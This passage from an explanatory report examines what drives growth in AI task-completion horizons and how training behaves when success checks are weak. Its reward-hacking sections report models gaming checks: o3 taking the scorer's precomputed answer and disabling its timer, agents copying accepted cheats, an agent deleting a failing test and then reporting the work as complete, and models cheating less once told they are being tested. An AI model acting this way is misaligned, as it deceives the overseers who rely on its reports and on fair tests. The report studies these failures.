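| Qwen3.8-27B, GRPO | Long programming tasks | 37.2% | 33.6% | 0.8 to 0.9 times |
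| Qwen3.8-27B, SPROUT | Long programming tasks | 37.2% | 40.7% | 1.2 to 1.3 times |

The conversion assumes that the tasks are about equally long and that training moves the whole curve without changing its slope. Neither assumption is quite true, so the last column shows only the rough size of the effect.

On GitHub issues, one training run increased the length of the tasks a model could finish by up to about a factor of two, or a little more. This is substantial, since doubling that length used to take seven months. On the long programming tasks, which are closest to what METR wants to measure, the changes were small enough to be due to chance. The models had practised on GitHub issues, and these experiments give little reason to think the benefit automatically extends to longer work.

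Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, METR's estimate of task length rose about 200-fold, or between seven and eight doublings. No single training run in the table produced a gain close to that. But commercial developers use far more computing power, and each new model can benefit from the traces of earlier ones. A model that already solves 62.7% of hard issues has almost certainly had agent training before, so a further run on it measures only the last part of that training's effect.

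METR measured a horizon of about six minutes for GPT-4o and about two hours for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, a twentyfold difference between models released less than a year apart. This would be strong evidence for the combined effect of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning if both models were built on the same base model, but public information does not establish that they were.

### Horizons without written reasoning

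Another way to look for the cause is to stop models from writing out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues did this in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by forcing 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, to begin with the answer. They used 43 sets of questions, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

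As in METR's method, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to each model's results. They estimated each question's difficulty in two ways. The first was the time a person needs with paper and a calculator, which Claude Opus 4.7 estimated for questions that had no human times. The second was the number of reasoning tokens o3-mini used in its shortest successful attempt out of eight.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes without written reasoning. Since 2019, this kind of horizon had doubled every 373 days, about half as fast as METR's ordinary horizon over the long run. Measured in o3-mini's tokens instead of minutes, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon had doubled every 437 days.

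Ward and colleagues report that the two trends separated after GPT-4. They conclude that most gains since then have come from written reasoning, not from an ability to work out more before writing anything. This fits what reinforcement learning is supposed to do, because a model that has to answer at once can't try an approach, see that it fails and switch to another.

The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 167 to 691 days, and METR's long-run figure of 196 days is near the fast end of that range. The interval for the token measure is narrower, at 341 to 571 days, which makes a trend as fast as METR's look less likely, although it leaves out uncertainty about the token counts. Both measures are clearly slower than METR's estimate for models since 2023, which has an interval of 107 to 161 days, but they cover a longer period.

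The ratio of 12 hours to three minutes does not mean that written reasoning makes models 240 times as capable, because the two horizons come from different models and different kinds of task. METR's tasks involve tools, files and the results of running programs, while many of the questions without written reasoning need only a short answer. A reasoning model may also do unusually badly when it has to answer at once, because its training has accustomed it to writing first. Ward and colleagues therefore treat three minutes as a lower bound on what the model can work out without writing out its reasoning.

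The comparison also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from other things that improve written reasoning. A model distilled from another model's traces benefits from writing out its reasoning, and so does a model that is allowed more tokens. In 17 of the training runs that Kou and colleagues examined, accuracy rose sharply while the word "wait" stayed nearly absent, so written reasoning can help even when the model doesn't visibly reconsider its steps.

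OpenAI researchers found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. The slower trend may therefore be a rough measure of what better pretraining contributes. If so, pretraining would account for one of the 2.8 doublings a year in the faster trend, which has a doubling time of 131 days.

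But the contributions can't simply be added together, because better pretraining also makes each written step more reliable. Sinha and colleagues' formula implies that a gain in per-step reliability too small to notice in a single answer can make the tasks a model finishes ten times as long. So pretraining may account for more than one of the 2.8 doublings, even if the model needs written reasoning to benefit from it.

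### More computing power for each task

Models can also finish longer tasks because they use more compute on each one. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from letting models use longer reasoning traces productively. In OpenAI's charts for o1, accuracy rose about twice as steeply with inference compute as with reinforcement learning compute.

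A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every later use, but somebody has to pay for inference on each task. If horizons grew mainly because models used more tokens, continued growth could make long tasks too expensive to be worth giving to an AI.

Greenblatt replies that AI costs can rise for two reasons. A model may cost more to run on tasks of the same length, or it may be doing longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. Extra spending accounts for the improvement only in the first case. He therefore compares the AI's cost with that of a person doing the same work.

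Suppose a programmer costs $100 an hour, an AI model finishes a task that would take the programmer one hour for $2, and a later model finishes a 12-hour task for $24. Both models cost 2% of what the programmer would. The later model must have improved in some way other than using more inference, because spending $24 on the earlier one would not normally have produced the same result. If the later model cost $600 instead, half the programmer's price, much of the gain might come from extra inference.

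Greenblatt's distinction is right, and it weakens any argument based on total spending alone. But it doesn't refute Ord's evidence from o1, where the problems stayed the same and only the computing power changed. To settle the question for time horizons, researchers would have to measure each model's success on the same tasks at several budgets and compare the full curves across generations.

The experiments on coding agents give some idea of how much a model can gain without training, if someone tells it when it has failed. When GPT-5.6 Luna could resume failed attempts at SPROUT's long programming tasks, knowing only that they had failed, its success rate rose from 42.5% to 53.1%. By the same conversion as before, this lengthens its horizon by 1.5 to 2 times, about as much as training did for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

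Reinforcement learning and inference compute overlap as explanations, however, because a base model often can't use a large inference budget. The unprepared Llama that Wang and colleagues trained filled its token limit with repetition, whereas R1-Zero's answers grew longer while its accuracy rose. Training made the longer answers useful, and producing them took more compute, so removing either the training or the extra compute would have eliminated much of the gain.

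With many attempts at a mathematics problem, a base model can often match a model trained with reinforcement learning. Repeated attempts help less on METR's tasks, where an agent may have to run a program and see the result before it can choose its next step. METR's time horizon also depends on the share of attempts that succeed, so training that makes a model reliable at tasks it used to finish only occasionally lengthens the horizon, even if the model learns no new method.

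### Better pretraining, tools and AI research

Pretraining also improved over the same years and could have improved all the later results. But in Epoch AI's analysis, models without reasoning training stayed on a separate, slower trend. If better pretraining had been the only cause, their progress should have sped up too. This argument is good but not decisive, because developers may have reserved their best base models for reasoning training. Mid-training makes the comparison even less clear, because it trains a base model on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning begins.

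Better tools seem to explain less. An agent runs inside a program that passes its commands to the computer and returns the results. In January 2026, METR replaced its own program, Vivaria, with Inspect and ran five models on the old tasks with both. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with Vivaria to 6.0 with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. The largest difference was about a factor of 1.5, and Inspect did not consistently give longer horizons. On the new suite, three models had nearly the same horizons with both programs.

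Both programs are general-purpose, and a carefully designed one might help more. METR chooses and adjusts the program for each model before measuring it, so newer models may benefit from better designs. Still, the effect would have to be very large to account for a rise from minutes to half a day.

If the acceleration had come mainly from scaling up reinforcement learning from a very low starting point, we would expect it to fade as further increases became expensive. But in November 2026, the length of tasks that AI can finish was doubling about every 3.6 months, and the doubling time had not returned to seven months. Developers may have found ways for models to learn more from each attempt, or something else may now be driving the acceleration.

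AI's growing part in research is one possible explanation for the further acceleration. In an assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributed most of this further acceleration to AI doing research and development. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the making of better ones.) The estimate covers only one company and doesn't identify which part of training the AI's research improved.

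Time horizons from 2026 are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than those from 2024 and early 2025. In the earlier period, the trend changed at the same time as the training, and models were not yet good enough to do much of the research themselves. If later models owe part of their progress to coding agents that wrote experiments and training code, reinforcement learning contributed indirectly, by producing those agents. Measuring a model's time horizon doesn't separate that contribution from what the model learned in its own attempts.

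## What happens when the success check is incomplete or missing?

METR's tasks and most of the tasks in the training experiments so far have automatic scores, but much other work has no reliable check. Sometimes the check misses part of the task. For example, an agent that adds 25 hours on the last Sunday in October passes the hidden test for the clock-change bug, although its March report is wrong. Sometimes the answer is right but the steps are wrong, as when a pupil simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes. Sometimes nobody knows for years whether the work succeeded. A lawyer may learn whether a contract clause holds only if the parties go to court over it, and most never do. Choosing a new research direction is another case, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

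### Reward hacking

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case of reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the intended task. OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring program had already computed the correct answer for comparison. The code o3 wrote found this answer in the running scoring program, returned it, and disabled the function that made the timer wait for the processor to finish. METR asked o3 ten times whether such a plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

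o3 did this kind of thing in 0.7% of runs on one of METR's task collections, and more than 43 times as often on another, RE-Bench. METR suggests that this is because the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though the tasks may also have been harder. On one of them, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" to the instructions left the rate at 80%.

The ImpossibleBench benchmark makes cheating easier to identify. Its programming tasks have tests that contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by violating the instructions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that more capable models cheated more often on it, except for Claude models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less.

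The newest figures for how often models cheat also vary widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model trained with reinforcement learning. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 everyday scenarios, gives 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, all released in November 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was still using.

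Cheating can also inflate scores substantially. Kouremetis (2026, *Every Model Cheats*) audited 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. On average, they passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. The strictest warning reduced the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, so instructions helped more than they did with o3. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its usual agent program, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated the runs with cheating.

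A model that rarely cheats on a test may cheat more in ordinary use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, but it suggests that some models behave better when they know they are being tested.

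### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

A fix can also pass incomplete tests without cheating. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each fix. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

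Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score. Some of the rejected fixes were merely wordy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem.

METR doesn't regard this as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one try, without the chance to respond to a reviewer that a human developer normally gets, and better prompts might have prevented many of the faults. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The study is better evidence about the tests than about the models' abilities, since the tests leave out much of what maintainers care about.

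The maintainers' acceptance rate also seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, as one would expect if training rewarded only the tests. But when METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, well within the margin of error.

In an earlier comparison, *Research Update* (2025), METR used larger code changes and judged by hand whether a project could merge them without substantial extra work. On 18 real tasks, agents often wrote working code that was hard to use as it stood because it lacked tests or fell short in formatting or general quality.

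Tests can also reject valid fixes because developers write them to check one specific change, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out. This seems to have been rare in METR's study. Maintainers also looked at failed fixes for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

### What a flawed check teaches

Suppose two attempts at the clock-change bug pass the hidden October test, one by fixing the cause and the other by adding an hour on that date. GRPO gives both the same advantage, so the update reinforces the shortcut as strongly as the real fix. If the shortcut passes more reliably over many groups, training will come to favour it.

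The resulting trace can still be full of trial and error. An agent may try one approach, see it fail, and find another that succeeds, all while investigating the scoring program instead of the bug. Rogero reprints reasoning in which OpenAI models, during training, worked out which results the tests examined and then skipped the actual task. He also cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. A model trained on such traces learns how to search for a weak check.

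Developers who collect successful attempts as training text would pass this on to other models. One percent of the 500,000 successful attempts the Qwen team kept would be 5,000, about as many traces as Tsui needed to give Llama a general habit of reconsidering. Tsui's model trained on nothing else, so the comparison shows only that a small share of a large collection is still a lot of examples.

Cheats can spread among agents even without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any submissions. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen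 an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. A record of failed attempts may therefore be unsafe to learn from even if it marks the failures.

A second model can filter out some of these traces. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language model was very good at detecting clear cases of reward hacking, and that extra hidden tests added little. But METR warns against simply penalising the cheating that a monitor catches, because this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. It suggests using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring program and then fixing them.

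The same habit can appear in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests deleted one that it couldn't get to work. It mentioned the deletion in its private reasoning but reported the conversion as complete.

### Checking the steps of a proof

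Outcome rewards discourage wrong steps indirectly, because a method that works by luck usually fails on other problems. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but doing the same in 26/64 gives 2/4, which is wrong. This indirect effect helps explain why the trained Qwen model in an earlier study reasoned more soundly than its base model, although its reward depended only on final answers.

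A proof, however, has no final answer to compare, since the problem already states what the solver has to show. A program can check every step if the proof is in a formal language such as Lean, but most mathematics is in ordinary prose. One alternative is a step-level reward, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes as a score at the end of each step in the trace. This still requires a way to judge whether each step is right.

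DeepSeek trained a model to do this for whole proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). Experts first gave proofs a score of 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor gaps and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to write a critique and predict the score, with a reward of

1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

If an expert gives a proof 0.5, a verifier that also predicts 0.5 earns this reward in full, even if the gap it reports does not exist. DeepSeek therefore trained another model to check whether the faults in the verifier's critique were real, and included the result in the verifier's reward.

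The verifier then scored proofs from a third model, the proof writer, which also assessed its own work and received part of its reward for assessing it accurately. A proof writer can thus receive a higher reward for reporting a gap than for leaving it unreported, which encourages it to find and repair mistakes before it finishes. With a lot of inference compute, the system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students.

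As the proof writer improves, it may learn to make errors that the verifier misses. To counter this, DeepSeek used more computing power for verification, generating many independent critiques of each difficult proof, and retrained the verifier on the results. This works as long as checking a proof remains easier than writing one.

### Scoring with a rubric

For most writing, there is no single standard as clear as whether a proof holds. Developers can instead give a model a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and let it score every attempt. If criterion j carries wⱼ points and cⱼ is 1 when the attempt meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

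Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Suppose a tenant asks whether her landlord has kept her deposit too long. The model that scores the answers has no access to legal databases. One answer gets the law right and cites the statute but no court cases, because the model that wrote it found none. Another gets the tenant's dates wrong and cites several convincing but invented cases.

| Criterion | Points | Careful answer | Answer with invented cases |
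|---|---|---|---|
| States the legal deadline correctly | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Applies it to the tenant's dates | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Supports each point with a court case | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 7 |

One criterion that the scoring model can't check is enough to make training favour the worse answer. Here the careful answer earns 0.6 and the answer with invented cases earns 0.7. GRPO magnifies this small difference because it divides by the standard deviation. In a group with four answers of each kind, the mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so every careful answer gets an advantage of −1 and every answer with invented cases gets +1. If the scoring model could look up the cases, the answer with invented cases would earn only 0.3 and the signs would be reversed.

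Rogero describes a similar problem at OpenAI, which used a reward model, a second model trained to score answers, to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the trained model mentioned them more often. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on its outputs, and they also mentioned these creatures more often. Users can easily spot goblins in an answer, but an invented court case is much harder to notice, especially for someone who asked because they don't know the law.

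Training with rubrics has still improved models. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI used a separate rubric for each question to train a small Qwen model on medicine and science. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the best version scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a single overall rating from a language model. But HealthBench also uses a language model to grade answers against rubrics, so it may miss some of the same errors as the reward.

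### The probability of a reference answer

If someone has already written a good answer, a model's own probabilities can serve as the reward, and developers don't need a program that recognises every correct wording. The model writes its reasoning, and the developers then calculate the probability it assigns to the reference answer. Suppose the question is why the shop's report loses orders, and the reference answer is "25-hour day", in three tokens. If the model's reasoning focuses on the "less than", the token probabilities might be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, which multiply to a reward of 0.09. If its reasoning includes the fact that the day ends at 11 p.m., they might be 0.8, 0.9 and 1, for a reward of 0.72.

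Quiet-STaR applied this idea to ordinary web text, using the words that come next in the text as the reference. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), Zhou, Liu and colleagues applied it to questions with reference answers, and reported results that matched or beat training with a separate model that checks answers. Their tests included science, general knowledge and mathematics.

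The reward favours reasoning that leads to one particular wording, so a correct answer of another kind may receive a low reward, as with Meta's reward for similarity to the human fix. Long references make this worse. A model that gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 95% gives the whole answer a probability of only 0.6%. Developers can average the probabilities instead of multiplying them, but then a few decisive words have little effect on the score if most of the other words are predictable. The method suits short factual answers much better than a legal brief, which can be good in many ways.

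### Agreement among a model's own answers

A model can learn even without a reference answer. It answers the same question several times, and every attempt that gives the most common answer earns a reward of 1. This often works almost as well as using the true answers, which is surprising because the reward is wrong whenever the most common answer is wrong.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain this in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training update combines the results from a whole batch of problems, and a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem. Correct votes on different problems tend to push the model in a common direction, while wrong votes usually push it in unrelated directions and so largely cancel.

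For a batch of B problems, a share ε of which have a wrong majority, they compare the size of the sideways push from errors with that of the correct update. If the errors and correct contributions are about equally large on each problem, the squared ratio is

R² = ε × (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

Here ρ_g measures how well the correct contributions align across problems, and ρₑ measures how well the errors align. A value of 0 means no common direction. Suppose 30% of majorities are wrong and ρ_g is 0.02, close to what the researchers measured. If the errors are unrelated, R is 0.22 for a batch of 256 problems and 0.08 for one of 2,560. If the errors align as well as the correct contributions, R falls only from 0.35 to 0.31 between the same two batch sizes, and it never drops below 0.3, however large the batch.

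The researchers tested this by corrupting true labels. Flipping 20% of them at random left the direction of the update intact. When they flipped the same share based on answer length, the update's similarity to the correct direction fell from 1 to 0.29, and at 31% the update pointed slightly the wrong way. The rubric for the tenant's question would cause this kind of shared error. Inventing cases earns points on every legal question, so a larger batch would not cancel the mistake.

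In a training run with Qwen3-4B-Base, rewarding agreement raised single-try accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 26.2 for rewarding true answers. But when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers, the gains were only 2.6 points for agreement and 9.9 for true answers. Rewarding agreement had mostly made the model give its usual answer more consistently, much as Yue and colleagues would expect. It also corrected some of the usual answers. Of 66 hard problems that the model had not trained on and whose most common answer was wrong before training, 13 had a correct one afterwards.

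The run lasted only 20 steps, and the researchers cite other work in which such training eventually collapsed. They expect agreement to fail as a check where a model has a widespread misconception. Agreement also requires answers that a program can compare, so it can work for numbers but not for legal briefs.

### Written feedback instead of a score

All these rewards end up as a number, even when the evaluator has much more information. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* describes Feedback Descent, a method that keeps the evaluator's explanation. The evaluator writes what is good and bad about a draft, and a language model revises the best drafts so far using all the earlier comments. This cycle repeats up to 1,000 times.

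One application was designing drug molecules that bind to a given protein. A simulator can score how well a molecule binds, but the score alone doesn't show why one molecule binds better than another. The written feedback might add that a molecule lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that would help it attach to the protein, but has a rigid core worth keeping. The next version can then combine that core with an amine. On average, the method needed 3.8 times fewer simulations than a reinforcement learning method built for this purpose. It also produced better prompts than GRPO on four language tasks.

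Feedback Descent improves a text, such as a prompt or the written formula of a molecule, and leaves the language model itself unchanged. The model can benefit from the feedback later only through what stays in the text. SPROUT and the work of Shi and colleagues go further by using feedback to produce better attempts and then training the model on them. All of these methods depend on correct feedback. For example, the simulator only estimates binding, and a molecule that binds well in simulation may still fail as a drug.

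### Which work has become trainable

The strongest evidence that training can work without a complete success check comes from proofs written in ordinary language. A verifier can examine every step, and the trained models perform well on difficult competitions made for people. Models can also be trained on short-answer questions in science and other subjects without a purpose-built checker, because the reward can come from a reference answer or from agreement among the model's own answers. Most of the evidence for using agreement comes from mathematics, though, where it could be compared with rewards based on true answers, which gave better results.

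The evidence is thinner for open-ended advice. Training with rubrics can make a model's medical answers score better on other rubrics, but this doesn't show whether doctors or patients would be better off with those answers. METR's maintainers found that a project would reject many fixes that passed software tests, even though such tests are far more exact than most rubrics. For law or medicine, the most useful evidence would be similar reviews by experts who did not write the rubric.

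When work takes years to prove successful, these methods replace the outcome with someone's current opinion of whether it will succeed. For example, a rubric for a contract can reward clauses that experienced lawyers consider safe. If those lawyers share a mistaken belief about what a court will decide, the model will learn it too, and nothing in training will correct it.

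## How well do these models do on work that no program can score?

Developers train models mainly on tasks that a program can score, but people also use them for many tasks that no program can score. If habits such as checking a result or dropping a failed approach carry over to those tasks, models should have improved at them too. This is slow to test, because people have to judge every result and often disagree. The evidence from 2026 is a few small studies and AI companies' records of their own researchers' work, and nearly all of it concerns AI research.

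### Tasks that people have to judge

According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws or making code faster. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, avoiding detection and modelling an adversary. The lack of an automatic score can't fully explain this weakness, because a program can easily record whether a monitor noticed an agent or an opponent beat it. However, developers may have had little reason to train for either.

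METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, a model designs a new test of some AI ability, and METR's researchers score the design. In the other, a model scores philosophical arguments, and METR compares its performance with people's.

METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But Newsroom America also reports that METR described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being one METR would want to run. If so, models have improved at designing evaluations but don't yet save METR any work.

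Evaluation design is hard to score because a test's faults may appear only after people have used it for a while. SWE-bench Verified was already a standard test when METR's maintainers rejected about half of the AI fixes that had passed it. A good designer has to anticipate such faults, and a program that could detect them all would make much of that work unnecessary.

The models did worse than people on the philosophical arguments. This is the more informative result, because the people's work showed that the models could have done better. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

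METR's conclusions about individual models have the same limits. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and called it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". It based this mainly on a task about training a small language model faster and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

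### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

A company's internal records cover far more work than METR's staff could score by hand. OpenAI published two reports on how its researchers use coding agents, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September 2026 and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November.

In November, agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

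A program can test whether inference code gives the right output and how fast it runs, while watching a training run requires judging whether a strange curve is worth worrying about. If checkability alone determined success, we might expect the models to have done better on the inference code. But the coding tasks were probably longer and had more interacting parts.

According to the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to examine each work session, estimate how long a person would need for the task and decide whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. The success rates therefore cover work that was messier than benchmark tasks but still had a recognisable result. They provide little evidence of how well agents do on tasks such as choosing a research direction, where the outcome often stays uncertain for months.

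In the six months before the September report, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Even a brief remark that the agent is looking at the wrong file corrects a mistake that the agent should have corrected itself.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a classification from Epoch AI that covers deciding what to work on, designing, building and running experiments, and analysing and communicating the results. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them.

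Researchers may delegate little planning because agents plan badly, because planning takes few words, or because researchers like doing it themselves. The office hours are easier to interpret. A researcher whose experiment won't start finds out within minutes whether the agent's repair worked, so researchers can easily rely on an agent for this kind of help even if it sometimes fails.

### How far real work falls below the benchmarks

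Naam argues that data like OpenAI's contradict the forecasts people make from METR's time horizons. He compares real work with benchmarks by the length of the tasks that models finish 80% of the time. The real-work figures come from OpenAI's data and similar data that Google published with its model Gemini 4 Argon. He gets the benchmark figures by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons.

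For the same models, the converted benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. When Naam used the best model available on September 1, he got a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also says that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

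Naam blames a selection bias in benchmarks. Benchmark makers need tasks that a program can mark as a success or failure, so they choose clearly defined ones and leave out the vague requests and unwritten requirements of ordinary work.

The larger ratios are less useful because they compare one company's models with the best model from any company. Even the 33-fold and 41-fold ratios depend on a series of conversions. No one measured the 26.7 hours directly, and METR's own measurements are unreliable above 16 hours. The uncertainty in human times that ErnestScribbler found could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is far too little to close a 33-fold gap by itself.

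The short horizons are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. If OpenAI's delegated tasks follow the same pattern, a slight improvement in an agent could raise its horizon from 12 minutes to 30, which would shrink the gap by a factor of 2.5.

Naam also lists the criticism that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for an analysis of data that nobody saved, for example. By contrast, people have completed most of METR's tasks. A small share of impossible tasks can shorten an 80% horizon a lot. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, whatever their length. An agent that finishes 80% of all 12-minute tasks then finishes 80/85 = 94% of the possible ones, and an agent that finishes 46% of all tasks of two to four hours finishes 46/85 = 54% of the possible ones. If we fit METR's logistic curve through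 these two points, with 2.8 hours as the middle of the longer range, we get β ≈ 1 and an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes, four times the original 12. The gap for the same models would fall from 33-fold to about eightfold. The 15% is invented and the two success rates may not come from exactly the same data, but the calculation shows how sensitive Naam's measure is to faulty tasks.

Researchers also choose what to delegate, which can bias the comparison in either direction. They may keep for themselves the work they expect an agent to fail at, which makes the agents look better than they are. But as agents improve, researchers hand over harder work, so the success rate rises more slowly than the agents' ability. OpenAI found that researchers increasingly delegated longer and higher-level tasks. The human times also differ, because METR times people who are new to the code, while an estimate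 of how long an OpenAI researcher needs may be based on someone who knows it well. If so, a 12-minute task at OpenAI might have counted as an hour on METR's scale.

Together these objections could account for much of the gap, but probably not all of it. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its employees assigned than on METR's original suite, which Newsroom America describes as easier and more verifiable. A severalfold gap in task length is plausible, but 133 times isn't a reliable estimate. Even a well-measured gap would mostly reflect how messy real tasks are rather than how hard their outcomes are to judge, because OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome it couldn't determine.

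### Running experiments and choosing between them

Two studies from August 2026 allow a better comparison between work that has a score and work that doesn't, because both studies concern AI safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as researchers at Anthropic, looking for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods reduced these faults more than ideas from 28 experienced researchers did.

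In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which research is worth doing. They used 92 pairs of safety proposals, and experts had labeled the better proposal in each pair. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers estimate that a human would reach 77%.

With 92 pairs, 60% is about 55 agreements, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Since this was the best of several models, its lead over guessing could easily be luck. Its lower score than people's is less likely to be luck, although the human figure is also an estimate. Humans disagreed with the labels on almost a quarter of the pairs, so even a perfect imitation of a typical expert would score just over 75%.

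In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance and one below it. With so few pairs, chance can produce a score slightly below 50%, so such a score doesn't mean that a model has bad taste. The newer models were better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, but their scores on this test showed no such improvement. METR's evaluation designs, by contrast, did get better over a year. Models may get better at writing an acceptable proposal sooner than at recognising the better of two.

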